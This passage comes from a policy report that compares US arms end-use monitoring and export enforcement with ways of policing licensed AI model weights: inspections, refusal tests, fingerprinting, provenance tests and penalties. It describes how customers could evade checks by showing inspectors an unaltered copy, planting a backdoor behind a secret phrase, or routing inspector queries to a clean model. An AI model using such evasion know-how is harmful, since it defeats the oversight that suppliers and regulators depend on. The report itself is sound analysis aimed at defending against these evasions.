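chance of a visit × chance that the customer shows the altered copy × chance that a test reveals the change.

The second probability assumes that the visit has taken place, and the third assumes that the inspector has the right copy. Because the three are multiplied together, the result is small if any one of them is very small.

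Testing for crude alterations is probably the least difficult part of an inspection. If the licence forbids all modification, the inspector can compute a checksum, a short code calculated from the entire weights file, and compare it with the checksum of the supplier's original. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code, so the comparison would show whether the file is the one the supplier delivered.

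Checksums are less useful when the customer is allowed to fine-tune, because harmless and harmful changes both alter the checksum. Engineers can also store the results of fine-tuning in a small separate file that the computer loads with the original weights. The checksum of the original weights would then still match, so the inspector would need to know about the second file.

The inspector could instead give the model a set of dangerous requests and check whether it refuses about as many as the supplier's version does. A model altered by the strongest methods in the TamperBench experiments would probably fail badly. However, a customer who expected the test could train the model to misbehave only after a secret phrase, and an inspector who did not know the phrase would see a well-behaved model. A customer with a second copy would not need to do this, because they could leave one copy unaltered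 and show the inspector that one.

The following numbers are invented to show how the three chances combine. The careless customer has weakened the model's safeguards by accident, or has not thought to hide the change. The concealing customer shows inspectors an unaltered copy and keeps the altered one elsewhere.

| Invented case | Visit | Altered copy shown | Test reveals it | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
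| Careless customer, occasional visits | 5% | 90% | 90% | 4% |
| Careless customer, a visit to everyone | 100% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Concealing customer, occasional visits | 5% | 2% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Concealing customer, a visit to everyone | 100% | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Concealing customer, a visit to everyone and a perfect test | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% |

Visiting every customer works well against careless ones but hardly at all against those who conceal their modifications. Even if the supplier also had a perfect test, it would miss 98 of every 100 concealed modifications. The other 2 per cent represents customers' mistakes, such as an engineer connecting the inspector to the wrong machine, and a well-organised customer might make fewer.

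Repeating the visits each year would help less than if they were independent, because a customer who has hidden a copy successfully once will probably hide it the same way next year. Ten independent visits, each with a 1.8 per cent chance of success, would give the supplier a chance of about 17 per cent, so the actual chance would be lower. Yearly inventories of missiles by serial number don't have this weakness, since a missile that its owner has sold will still be missing at the next count.

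A supplier might try to improve its chance of finding an altered model by demanding access to every computer on the premises, without notice. Full access would make concealment less convenient, and surprise would help because companies are usually notified first, which gives them time to restore the original file. But the altered copy could be on a portable drive in somebody's house or on a rented computer in another country, and no reasonable right of access would extend that far. A bank or defence contractor would also have good reasons to refuse a search of its entire network. If the contract required one anyway, many honest customers would refuse, so the supplier would learn less from a refusal.

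### What a visit could verify

Inspectors could still confirm a good deal about a customer's conduct, provided that the licence asks for things they can see.

Security is the most straightforward thing to inspect. An inspector can see where the customer keeps the weights, who has permission to open them, whether the machines that hold them are connected to the internet, and whether former employees have lost their access. American officials ask similar questions about missile stores. A customer has little reason to fake good security, since it presumably wants to keep thieves away from an expensive product. Poor security is fairly common among arms buyers. Lack of secure storage accounted for 11 unfavourable Blue Lantern results in fiscal 2024 and five in fiscal 2025.

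Access logs are more informative but easier to manipulate. A log records who opened or copied a file and when. An inspector could compare it with the list of authorised staff and ask about anything unusual, such as a complete copy made late on a Sunday. But the customer controls the machines that write the log and could delete an entry before the visit. Deleting entries would be harder if the machines immediately sent each one to the supplier or an independent company. Even then, the log would cover only the machines that the customer had connected to the system. If somebody took an unrecorded copy, the log would not show anything done to that copy.

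An inspector can also test the model in declared service, the one the customer says its staff or clients use. In a hospital, the inspector could sit at an ordinary terminal and send test requests by the same route as the doctors, which would show whether the model still refuses dangerous requests and whether the separate filters are running. This is a better test than examining a file in a meeting room, because the customer would have to replace the working model to deceive the inspector, which might disrupt other people's work.

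A customer could program its system to recognise the inspector's requests and send them to an unaltered copy of the model. The supplier could make this harder by varying the requests and sending some at unpredictable times between visits. The customer would then need to keep up the deception all year. For a company with thousands of users, that would probably involve enough engineers to make a leak likely.

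The test covers only the declared service, but most people use that version, so an accidental loss of safeguards would do much of its harm there. A customer that had lost safeguards by accident would not know there was a problem to hide, and might well be grateful to learn of it. The 81 per cent in the table is invented, but the reasoning behind it suggests that visits would be quite good at finding accidental losses.

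A licence that sets a standard test of refusals should therefore say that the test applies to the declared service, where an inspector could check the result in an afternoon. The supplier would probably still want to ban weakening the safeguards in any other copy, but it should not treat a good result on the test as evidence about those copies.

Inspectors would also need the right skills. A BIS officer can tell whether a crate contains the right machine, but testing a language model or reading server logs takes different training. The bureau has struggled to find specialists before. A former official told congressional staff that the bureau had only one employee proficient in Mandarin during that official's time there, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Suppliers have engineers with the right skills, but a customer may be reluctant to let a supplier's staff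 inspect its systems, especially if the two companies compete.

Inspection visits make sense mainly for licensed weights. An open-weight release has no specific recipient to visit, and a supplier that hosts its model can run the same tests on its own machines.

### Checking before delivery

BIS makes 33 post-shipment visits for every pre-licence check. That may be reasonable for machine tools, which an officer can still find and count a year later. For model weights, pre-licence checks should probably outnumber post-delivery visits, because the customer can copy the file within minutes of receiving it and the supplier cannot get it back.

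Checks before delivery could reveal many of the problems that Blue Lantern officials report, including buyers who refuse to cooperate, have a bad record, store items insecurely or do not exist. A visit could establish that a company has the business it describes, that its computers are secure enough and that its engineers understand what they may change. A customer still waiting for the weights also has a reason to answer questions and fix a badly protected server, and the supplier can withhold the weights until it does.

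Inspection before delivery is easier for software than for arms. The supplier could first send a harmless dummy file of the same size and ask the customer to store it, load it and record access to it as if it were the model. Inspectors could then watch these arrangements in use and correct them before the supplier sends the real model.

None of this would expose a customer who had prepared carefully. An intelligence service could set up a real company with real products, pass the inspection and remove the safeguards the following week. A company could also pass in good faith and decide to remove them two years later, after a takeover or a change of government. Some Blue Lantern checks address this second risk by reviewing the management and security of foreign companies acquired by other foreign firms. A model licence could require the customer to report a change of ownership and accept a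 new inspection before receiving the next version.

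## Tracing individual weapons and individual copies of a model

Inspections cover only the places that a recipient lets officials see. When a weapon turns up somewhere else, officials can still read its serial number and look up which government received it. The strictest American monitoring depends on these numbers, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have shown how hard it is to keep records of them up to date. Model weights have no serial number, although researchers have proposed several substitutes.

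### Serial numbers, seals and yearly counts

Enhanced end-use monitoring covers a short list of items. The list includes Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, Javelin anti-tank missiles, Tomahawk cruise missiles and portable night-vision devices, according to the Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024). To propose a new item, a military department needs the signature of a general, an admiral or a senior civilian official. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) also requires the department to consider whether an unauthorised transfer could arm terrorists, deprive the United States of an important military or intelligence advantage, or compromise encryption inside the item.

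Each item's serial number goes into a central database. The first inventory is due within 90 days of that entry, and each later one within 365 days of the one before. If nobody has counted an item by the deadline, the database marks it "delinquent". Recipients also have to report the missiles they fire, since a missile used in training would otherwise look the same in the records as a stolen one.

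Seals on storage containers are a further check. One official told GAO that if he found a broken seal during an inventory, he examined the missile for tampering.

DSCA also sends teams to review how well the system works in each country. It gives American staff there 90 days' notice of which items it will examine, and the recipient also learns of the visit well in advance. Advance notice does less harm here than it would with model weights, because a government that has sold a missile can't easily show inspectors another with the same serial number.

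### Ukraine

In February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion, most American staff left the embassy in Kyiv and the US European Command suspended enhanced monitoring in the country. Thousands of listed weapons arrived over the following months. American officials resumed some counting in July at logistics hubs in a neighbouring country, and by October they were doing limited inventories inside Ukraine. DSCA had no procedure for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022, when new rules allowed a recipient to count its own weapons, for example with barcode scanners, and report the results.

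DoD OIG sampled 303 items from the database to check how many had been counted between February 2022 and March 2023. American staff had counted 15 inside Ukraine and 47 at a hub, and Ukrainian forces had counted 73. On 1 April 2023, 192 of the 303 were delinquent.

The figures then improved quickly, according to DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024).

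| Date | Delinquent share of listed items | Value of delinquent items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2023 | 87% | not given |
| 2 June 2023 | 60% | $1.005 billion of $1.699 billion (59%) |
| 31 May 2024 | 12% | about $200 million of $2.61 billion (8%) |

The main reason was that Ukrainian forces began to send inventory reports every quarter. American officials used the reports to confirm that many weapons were still there, and to reclassify weapons that Ukraine had fired, lost or seen destroyed, which took them off the delinquent list. Reclassifying them was right, but it means that some of the improvement came from learning that weapons were gone.

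The reports contained mistakes. Ukrainian forces had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or fired and later found them on hand. The database also omitted some weapons that were in Ukraine, including night-vision devices that the United States had supplied directly.

Weapons that reached Ukraine through other governments were especially hard to track. The State Department approves such transfers, but it had no agreement with the Defense Department on notifying the officials who keep the inventories of them. The database had no inventory data for 30 per cent of these items. A supplier that lets customers pass on licensed weights would face the same problem unless it updated its list of holders with every approved transfer.

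### Israel

DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) assessed how well the Defense Department had monitored the listed weapons there. Its main finding, according to Defense News reporter Noury, was that the department maintained records for 69 per cent of them before the war in Gaza but only 44 per cent by November 2024.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the responsible office at the American embassy was short-staffed and that State Department travel restrictions limited its visits. The Israeli army was also already using many of the weapons. The office kept recording Israeli reports of weapons used in combat, but much of the database was out of date. Many entries didn't show whether an item was in storage, deployed or unavailable for inspection.

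Even before the war, almost a third of the items had no maintained records, although the country had a long military relationship with the United States and, according to the audit, a largely compliant monitoring programme. Wartime conditions explain much of the later decline but not this earlier gap.

### A missing record is not a missing weapon

A missile listed as delinquent may be in its crate, with a unit at the front, already fired or with smugglers, and the database entry looks the same in each case. The Ukraine figures are therefore poor evidence of theft, and DoD OIG said that its evaluation did not cover whether any weapons had been diverted. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps ‘delinquent’ tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* reports that Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that the department saw no evidence of "systemic diversion".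 He also conceded that some things in a war go unseen. The Israel audit likewise cautions that incomplete monitoring doesn't imply misuse.

Poor records make theft harder to notice. About two-thirds of the items still delinquent in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and nobody had ever counted 91 per cent of those. More than half of the uncounted items were expendable, such as Javelin and Stinger missiles. Ukraine didn't record the serial numbers of the items it fired in 2022 and 2023, so DoD OIG judged that Ukrainian forces had probably fired many of the uncounted ones. That is very plausible, but the records would look the same for a missile that had been sold in 2022.

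A serial number is also useful when a weapon reappears, but only if someone investigates. In 2022 the State Department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. DSCA's incident records contained the missile's serial number, but the State Department official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated, and the case was closed in 2024.

Model weights can leak without any copy going missing, so tracing a leaked copy to its source is a more realistic aim than counting copies.

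### What a serial number for weights would have to survive

Deleting a customer's name from the description attached to a model leaves no trace, whereas filing the serial number off a rifle usually leaves a visible mark. A checksum can't be used to trace an altered copy either, because any change to the weights changes it completely. The supplier needs a model fingerprint, a detectable trait that links an altered model to the one it came from.

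*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists four changes to a model that a fingerprint should survive. Fine-tuning is the most common, and researchers have long used it as their main test. The others are quantisation, merging and pruning (removing numbers or whole structures that contribute little). People make all of these changes for ordinary reasons, so a fingerprint may disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

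### Marks planted for each recipient

The closest equivalent to a serial number is a mark that the developer plants in each copy of a model before delivery. Suppose a developer with 40 customers writes a different set of secret questions with unusual answers for each one, then briefly fine-tunes that customer's copy to give those answers. It keeps a list of which customer each set belongs to. If a suspicious model appears later, the developer tests it with all 40 sets. If the model gives the answers planted for customer 17, it probably came from customer 17's copy.

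The developer can allow for some damage to the mark. Suppose there are ten questions per customer and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving any one of the planted answers. The chance that it would give at least five of the ten is about

252 × (0.001)^5 ≈ 2.5 × 10^-13,

where 252 is the number of ways to choose five questions from ten. Five matches would therefore be very strong evidence. If fine-tuning left each planted answer with a 60 per cent chance of surviving, at least five would remain about 83 per cent of the time. With a 30 per cent chance, the figure would drop to 15 per cent. These numbers are invented and treat the answers as independent. In practice the same training run might well erase most of them together.

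*iSeal* (2025) describes a planted fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can trigger. The researchers compared 100 responses from each original model with 100 from its marked version. The scores separated clearly, which suggested that the test could tell every marked model from the unmarked ones. To see whether the mark would last, they fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. This is a fair imitation of how someone might make a stolen model more useful, but a milder test than a determined attempt to erase the mark. They also tried three guessed keys to test whether an outsider could trigger the fingerprint or falsely claim to own the model.

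Many older marks are fragile. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) explains that they depend on the model continuing to give particular answers to particular questions, or on trigger signals that others can detect. All four changes listed in the survey can weaken them, and a change to the operator's standing instructions to the model can too, even though it doesn't alter the weights.

Newer designs spread the mark across a model's ordinary answers, so no single answer has to contain a secret phrase. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), the owner chooses a subject area and writes private templates for organising answers about it. Another language model writes examples that follow the templates, and the owner fine-tunes the protected model on these examples and other data. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it natural questions on the subject, looks for the templates in its conclusions and adds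 up the evidence over many answers.

The researchers report that this fingerprint remained detectable after fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning and distillation. The distillation result is the most striking, because the distilled model doesn't contain the original's weights. Such a fingerprint could help enforce terms that cover distilled models, as Google's terms for Gemma do.

But a test that recognises the owner's model doesn't necessarily identify the customer. To do that, the supplier would need a different set of templates for each customer, and the sets would have to remain distinct after later training. Customers who compared their copies might also find the differences and try to remove them. And a mark that traced a leaked copy to customer 17 wouldn't show whether the customer leaked it or someone stole it from the customer's server.

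The supplier also has to mark a model before delivering it. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that marks can't be added to models that have already been released or leaked. In an open-weight release, everyone downloads the same file, so a mark can identify the developer's model but not the person who altered it. With hosted access, customers receive no copy to mark.

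### Natural resemblance

A model's weights also act as a fingerprint, even if no one has added an identifying mark. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Someone with the weights of both a released model and a suspected copy can therefore measure how closely they match to judge whether one came from the other.

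One simple measure is cosine similarity. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights of one model, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the corresponding weights of the other, it is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …)).

Identical files score 1. Two unrelated lists of n random numbers centred on zero typically score within about 1/√n of zero, which is roughly 0.00001 for seven billion numbers. Real weights aren't purely random, so an investigator would first have to measure how unrelated models score, but the gap between related and unrelated models should still be wide. If fine-tuning shifted the weights by a hundredth of their overall size in an unrelated direction, the score would be about 0.99995. Averaging the supplier's weights equally with an unrelated set of the same overall size would still give a score of about 0.7.

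This comparison requires the suspect model's file, which the supplier can get if someone has published it but not if a company only offers the model as a service. A holder can also reorganise a model's weights without changing its answers, so a simple comparison can miss a real derivative. Even a match identifies only the model family. If all 40 customers received the same weights, a leaked derivative would resemble all of their copies equally, so the supplier couldn't tell from the comparison whose copy it came from.

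If only the answers are available, the supplier can compare those, but unrelated models often agree. Asking for the capital of France reveals nothing about descent, because nearly every model knows it. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting* tries to reduce this problem with questions that limit the possible answers, which also makes the answers easier to score than free text. The paper notes that models with the same public knowledge may still choose the same answers, so the questions also have to draw out something peculiar to the original model.

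### Testing descent through questions alone

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) turns the comparison of answers into a statistical test. The investigator sends many random, varied prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and a group of unrelated models, then counts how often the parent's and each unrelated model's outputs match the suspect's. The test is whether the suspect matches the supposed parent significantly more often than it matches the closest unrelated model.

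In a simplified example, a suspect model matches the parent on 300 of 1,000 prompts and the closest unrelated model on 200. By a standard test for comparing two proportions, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in eight million tries. If heavy fine-tuning had reduced the parent's matches to 220, chance would produce the gap about 14 per cent of the time, and the investigator could conclude very little. No fixed percentage of matches could serve as the threshold, because the expected similarity depends on how much someone has changed the model.

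The result also depends on which unrelated models the investigator includes. Two companies may separately train models on much the same text, and those models may agree unusually often. If the comparison group includes no models trained on similar text, one company's model could wrongly look like a derivative of the other's. The figure of one in eight million does not rule out this error, because it accounts only for chance and not for a badly chosen comparison group.

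*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. A palimpsest is a manuscript whose earlier writing is still partly visible beneath later writing. Similarly, every training example leaves some trace in a language model, but later examples weaken the traces of earlier ones.

The developer randomly shuffles its training examples and records the order. It then estimates how well the suspect model predicts each example and checks whether the model does better on examples that came later in training. A model trained separately on the same text should show no such pattern, because its training did not depend on the developer's shuffle.

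The random shuffle also makes the strength of the evidence easy to calculate. For n examples, the rank correlation between an unrelated model's predictions and the training order would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). With 10,001 examples, the standard deviation is 0.01, so a correlation of 0.05 would be five standard deviations above zero. A correlation that high would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tries. However, a developer couldn't run the test without a record of the training order, and later training could weaken the traces until the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

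*Stemma* (2026) uses detailed access to the original model to design questions whose answers should reveal whether a suspect model is related to it, then asks them through an ordinary text interface. It counts two models as related if they are the same or if one descends from the other, even when their operators have set them up differently. The test assumes that the suspect's operator may know the general method but has not adapted the model or its interface to evade it. That assumption is reasonable for a company that has carelessly used a model outside its licence. An operator who expected the test could try to recognise unusual questions and change the answers, much as a customer might deceive a visiting inspector.

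These methods all find evidence of shared ancestry. A model that a customer fine-tuned with permission may match the original just as closely as one whose refusals somebody removed, so the supplier would have to test separately whether the model still refuses.

### False alarms in a large repository

A supplier might want to search for derivatives without a suspect in mind. Suppose it tests every model in a public repository of two million, using a test that wrongly flags an unrelated model once in 1,000 tries. The expected number of false alarms is

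2,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 2,000.

If the repository contained 100 undeclared derivatives and the test found 90 of them, the supplier would have about 2,090 flagged models, of which only about 4 per cent would be derivatives. It could not reasonably accuse the people behind all of them. If the supplier also checked every model for 40 separate customer marks, with the same error rate for each check, it would expect about 80,000 false matches.

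The same test would be much more convincing against a single suspect. If other evidence already suggested a 50 per cent chance that the suspect's model was a derivative, and the test detects 90 per cent of true derivatives, a positive result would raise that chance to about 99.9 per cent. A starting estimate of 50 per cent might be justified for a company whose model appeared soon after it lost access to the original, but not for a name drawn at random from a repository.

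To expect fewer than one false alarm among two million models, the supplier needs a false-alarm rate below one in two million. The planted questions and the test of training order could both reach this in principle with a stricter threshold, but they would then miss more derivatives that have changed a great deal. Adding a second test with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would reduce the 2,000 false alarms to about two, provided that the tests made unrelated mistakes. Two tests based on similar answers might well be wrong about the same models.

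The best procedure is probably to list candidates with a simple test and check them with a more demanding one. The supplier could then look at each model's publication date, size and structure, and at what its maker says about its origin. A court would presumably want this supporting evidence too.

### What a match can establish

Suppose a model without refusals appears on a public website. The supplier downloads it, finds that the weights closely resemble those of its own model, and recovers seven of the ten answers it planted in customer 17's copy. This evidence is at least as good as what most arms investigators would have about a recovered missile. The supplier can ask customer 17 who had access to the file, examine the customer's logs, and refuse to send the next version until it gets an explanation.

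A supplier could also use a query test to expose a company that sells access to an altered model while claiming to have built its own. The supplier would need only an ordinary account with that company. Tracing adds most to licence inspections in such cases, because it also works on companies that never signed a licence and that the supplier has no right to inspect.

But the supplier can only check a model it has access to. If a laboratory removes a model's safeguards and runs it only on its own computers, the supplier has no file to compare and no interface to query, so it can't detect the planted marks even if they are all intact. A military or criminal group that wants help with its own work loses very little by keeping the model private.

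Tracing also cannot undo an alteration. Recovering a stolen missile prevents anyone else from firing it, but copies of a leaked model that other people have already downloaded will keep working after the supplier identifies it.

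## Penalties and the supplier's leverage

Identifying a customer that has leaked or altered a model achieves little unless a penalty follows. For arms and dual-use goods, governments can fine or prosecute the people responsible, blacklist a company, or stop selling to a foreign state. Some of these penalties are very large, but they are slow, and the largest recent ones fell on sellers, whereas the worry with model weights is mainly about what the buyer does.

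### Why few arms violations lead to punishment

A foreign government that substantially violates its agreement can lose future sales and also deliveries under earlier ones, which is a serious threat to an air force halfway through buying a fleet. But the president can let cash sales and deliveries under earlier sales continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm American security. Congress can override that certification.

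The State Department rarely needs the exception. According to GAO, the Defense Department was tracking 158 incidents in February 2025 that might have violated transfer agreements. The State Department, which investigates them, had reported only three violations to Congress since January 2019. One was a failure to secure equipment. The other two occurred in one country, where a hostile armed group was operating American-supplied vehicles. The department classed all three as non-substantial, so none could trigger the ban.

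The 158 incidents are only potential violations, and some were probably trivial. In one case, the State Department decided that a partner had not misused an aircraft, because the agreement had never clearly limited its use. But GAO found that, for most of the incidents, officials could not show they had considered whether a report was needed.

Much of the explanation is administrative. The office responsible had no written procedure for investigating an incident, no deadlines and no guidance on what to report. The law requires a report when a substantial violation "may have occurred", but officials usually waited until they had confirmed one. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had been with the office for more than three years. Of the 105 closed cases, 73 had no clear finding on record. Officials answered GAO's questions partly by searching old emails, and one did not remember an open case about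 a military vehicle that had allegedly gone to a terrorist organisation.

Concern for diplomatic relations also discourages punishment. A Defense Department official told GAO that staff might not report badly stored night-vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the partner. GAO examined 12 incidents closely and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the governments involved while the investigations were under way. One partner was suspected of tampering with an American weapon in November 2023. Fifteen months later, the investigation was unfinished and the United States was considering sending that partner similar weapons.

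The State Department does sometimes act on violations. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars. It also accepted all of GAO's recommendations, including those for written procedures and proper records. Even with better procedures, though, a supplier that wants to keep a customer has a reason not to investigate a breach too closely.

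### Fines on exporters

Enforcement is more active for dual-use goods. In fiscal 2025, investigations by the Bureau of Industry and Security led to 65 criminal convictions. The bureau also completed 53 administrative actions, sent 455 warning letters and issued 29 denial orders, which cut convicted parties off from American exports. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026).

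Penalties rose sharply in 2025:

| Calendar year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Indictments | 112 | 162 |

Administrative penalties increased about twentyfold in value, while indictments increased by less than half. Much of the difference comes from one case, against Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip-design software. It accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties for fiscal 2025. The other 52 actions averaged about $250,000. The convictions are also varied, and include people who smuggled guns to Mexico and trafficked drugs.

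The Cadence case is probably the closest precedent for model weights, because much of what the company exported was software. The customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, which the United States had blacklisted in February 2015. According to *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cadence's export control officer told staff about the blacklisting on the day it happened, but employees in China kept selling to the university under an alias. The head of sales there told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. University staff downloaded the software from Cadence's own website.

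Cadence eventually froze the account, but then agreed to let the customer transfer its contracts to Phytium, a closely linked Chinese chip company, so the software that Cadence had already exported illegally passed to a second recipient. The sales came to about $45.3 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). The penalty came almost ten years after the first violation.

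In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay an even larger penalty of $252 million. It had shipped about $126 million worth of machines through South Korea to a blacklisted Chinese company, which the Reuters reporters Freifeld and Ward identify as SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allowed, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

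In both cases the seller paid. The university and SMIC were already on the blacklist and were not parties to the settlements. A similar case over model weights would punish a developer for sending them to the wrong customer. It would be harder to punish a customer that was entitled to the weights and later removed the safeguards, unless the export licence had forbidden their removal.

American law can reach foreign companies too. Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) reports that the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence between 2020 and 2024. Bosch avoided prosecution by cooperating, and Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that it was the first company to do so under a new Justice Department policy. Fines for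 passing on information can be as large as those for passing on goods. *BAE Systems fined $36m over 104 US arms export violations* (Overton, 2026) describes a penalty on the British arms company's American branch that partly concerned military data sent to China. A multinational that gave licensed weights to a forbidden recipient could expect similar treatment.

Punishment takes a long time, however. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the bureau had opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and that only seven had closed. A case usually takes four to five years, so most of these were too recent to have finished, and the low number of closures isn't good evidence of lax enforcement. The auditors had planned to assess how well the bureau pursued violators, but there were too few completed cases. They found, though, that specialists had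 failed to open an investigative lead after seven of the 38 unfavourable checks.

A delay of four or five years is a particular problem for AI because by the time the government punished a company for altering a model, the model would be obsolete and any harm would be long past. Larger fines would not fix this. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that pending legislation could raise fines further, but also that the government has cut back on training and outreach for exporters. Those cuts could well lead to more accidental breaches.

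### When a breach pays

A simple model of deterrence compares what someone gains from a breach with what they can expect to lose. If G is the gain, p the chance of punishment and S its size, the threat deters a person who cares only about money when

p × S > G.

If a seller makes a profit of 30 per cent on an illegal sale and risks a fine of twice the sale's value, the chance of punishment has to exceed 15 per cent for the expected fine to outweigh the profit. If the fine arrives five years later and the seller discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the fine is worth about 62 per cent as much today, so the chance has to exceed 24 per cent. Prison sentences and a damaged reputation would lower these thresholds, but even the maximum fine is a weak deterrent if the government catches one illegal sale in 20.

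A maximum penalty based on the sale's value also suits machines better than model weights. A customer might pay $500,000 for a licence to a model that could do far more damage than that, but the maximum penalty, at twice the price, would be only $1 million. For very cheap sales, the law instead sets a fixed maximum of only a few hundred thousand dollars per violation.

The next table makes the same comparison for three recipients who are thinking of removing a model's safeguards, using invented dollar figures. The last column shows the gain divided by the loss, which is the chance of punishment above which a breach stops being worthwhile.

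| Recipient | Gain from the breach | Loss if punished | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational company | $2 million | $200 million | 1% |
| Small foreign laboratory | $1 million | $4 million | 25% |
| Anonymous downloader | $500 | $5,000 | 10% |

The multinational could face fines in several countries, lawsuits from its customers and the loss of American technology it uses every day. A 1 per cent chance of punishment seems achievable, since any of its engineers might report the breach. Inspections alone might not produce that chance. In the earlier invented example, inspectors visited every customer and caught 1.8 per cent of those who concealed an altered model. If officials punished only half of those caught, the chance of punishment would be 0.9 per cent.

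A company's employees may have different incentives from the company itself. Cadence's sales staff in China earned commissions for meeting their quotas, and the company paid the fine years later. An engineer facing a deadline may likewise remove a model's refusals, expecting to have changed jobs before anyone finds out. Penalties on the company work only if they lead it to supervise its staff, which is presumably why the Applied Materials settlement requires repeated audits. The employees and executives responsible for the Applied Materials shipments have left the company.

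The small foreign laboratory may have no American assets or customers, so a fine would be hard to collect. The main threat is blacklisting, which would cut it off from American chips and later versions of the model. How much that hurts depends on who is in office. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report, which is openly hostile to the previous administration, officials under President Biden granted more than 2,100 licences for sales to blacklisted companies. The bureau granted 16 in the last nine months of 2025. Even a strict blacklist would not raise the chance of catching this laboratory to 25 per cent if it keeps the model on its own computers. If the laboratory works for a government that wants the altered model, that government may cover its losses and protect its staff from arrest.

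An anonymous downloader's chance of being punished is close to zero because nobody knows who they are. Raising the penalty a hundredfold, to $500,000, would reduce the chance of punishment needed to deter them to 0.1 per cent, which is probably still far above the actual chance.

### What the supplier can still withhold

Fines require a court or a government agency. A supplier can cut off a customer much faster, but this hurts only a customer that still needs something from the supplier. Model weights, unlike aircraft, need no spare parts, so the main thing a supplier can still withhold is the next version.

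Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a Chinese supplier gives up its hold over a model's weights when it ships them, but that the countries adopting the model still depend on the supplier for future releases. The dependence grows as engineers learn one family of models and build tools around it. Sharma considers this dependence shallow for now, because a ministry that can retrain its system on an American model within a few months can easily switch suppliers.

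The strength of this threat depends on how good the alternatives are. Suppose a supplier releases a better model every six months and cuts off a customer for a breach. Without an alternative, the customer would be six months behind after the next release and a year behind after the second. If it can switch to a rival model that stays four months behind the supplier's best, the supplier's leverage is limited to roughly a four-month lag and the work of switching. That might worry a software company in a competitive market, but it would matter little to a hospital that uses the model to summarise notes.

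The threat of withholding future versions is weakest against the recipients who cause the most concern. A group that wants help with one attack may find the current version good enough and have no interest in the next.

Open-weight developers keep some commercial leverage. Sharma notes that the licence for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. This gives the company some influence over big cloud companies, which need a good relationship with it and can't easily hide what they host, but very little over someone who runs the model privately.

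### Chinese substitutes

A customer that loses an American supplier can now download a strong Chinese model without telling anyone. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that a Mozilla study put them four months behind the American frontier. Later results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covered in VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026), suggest that the gap may be larger than people had estimated. Sharma cites independent measures that place Kimi K3 within one generation of the leading American models.

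These estimates disagree partly because each reduces many abilities to a single figure. A model can be nearly level at answering questions and much further behind at long tasks, so a supplier may have considerable leverage over one customer and almost none over another. But even if the less favourable estimates are right, the models would be good enough for most businesses. Many developers have already switched or never used anything else. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the past year, more than any other country's.

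The supply does not depend on one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of capable Chinese ones. If the United States blacklisted Moonshot, which the administration is reportedly considering, other Chinese laboratories could continue to publish. The Chinese government could restrict all of them at once, and Sharma reports that it has considered controls on the weights of the most advanced models. But the government's October proposal would exempt open-source technologies, so a general halt does not look likely soon.

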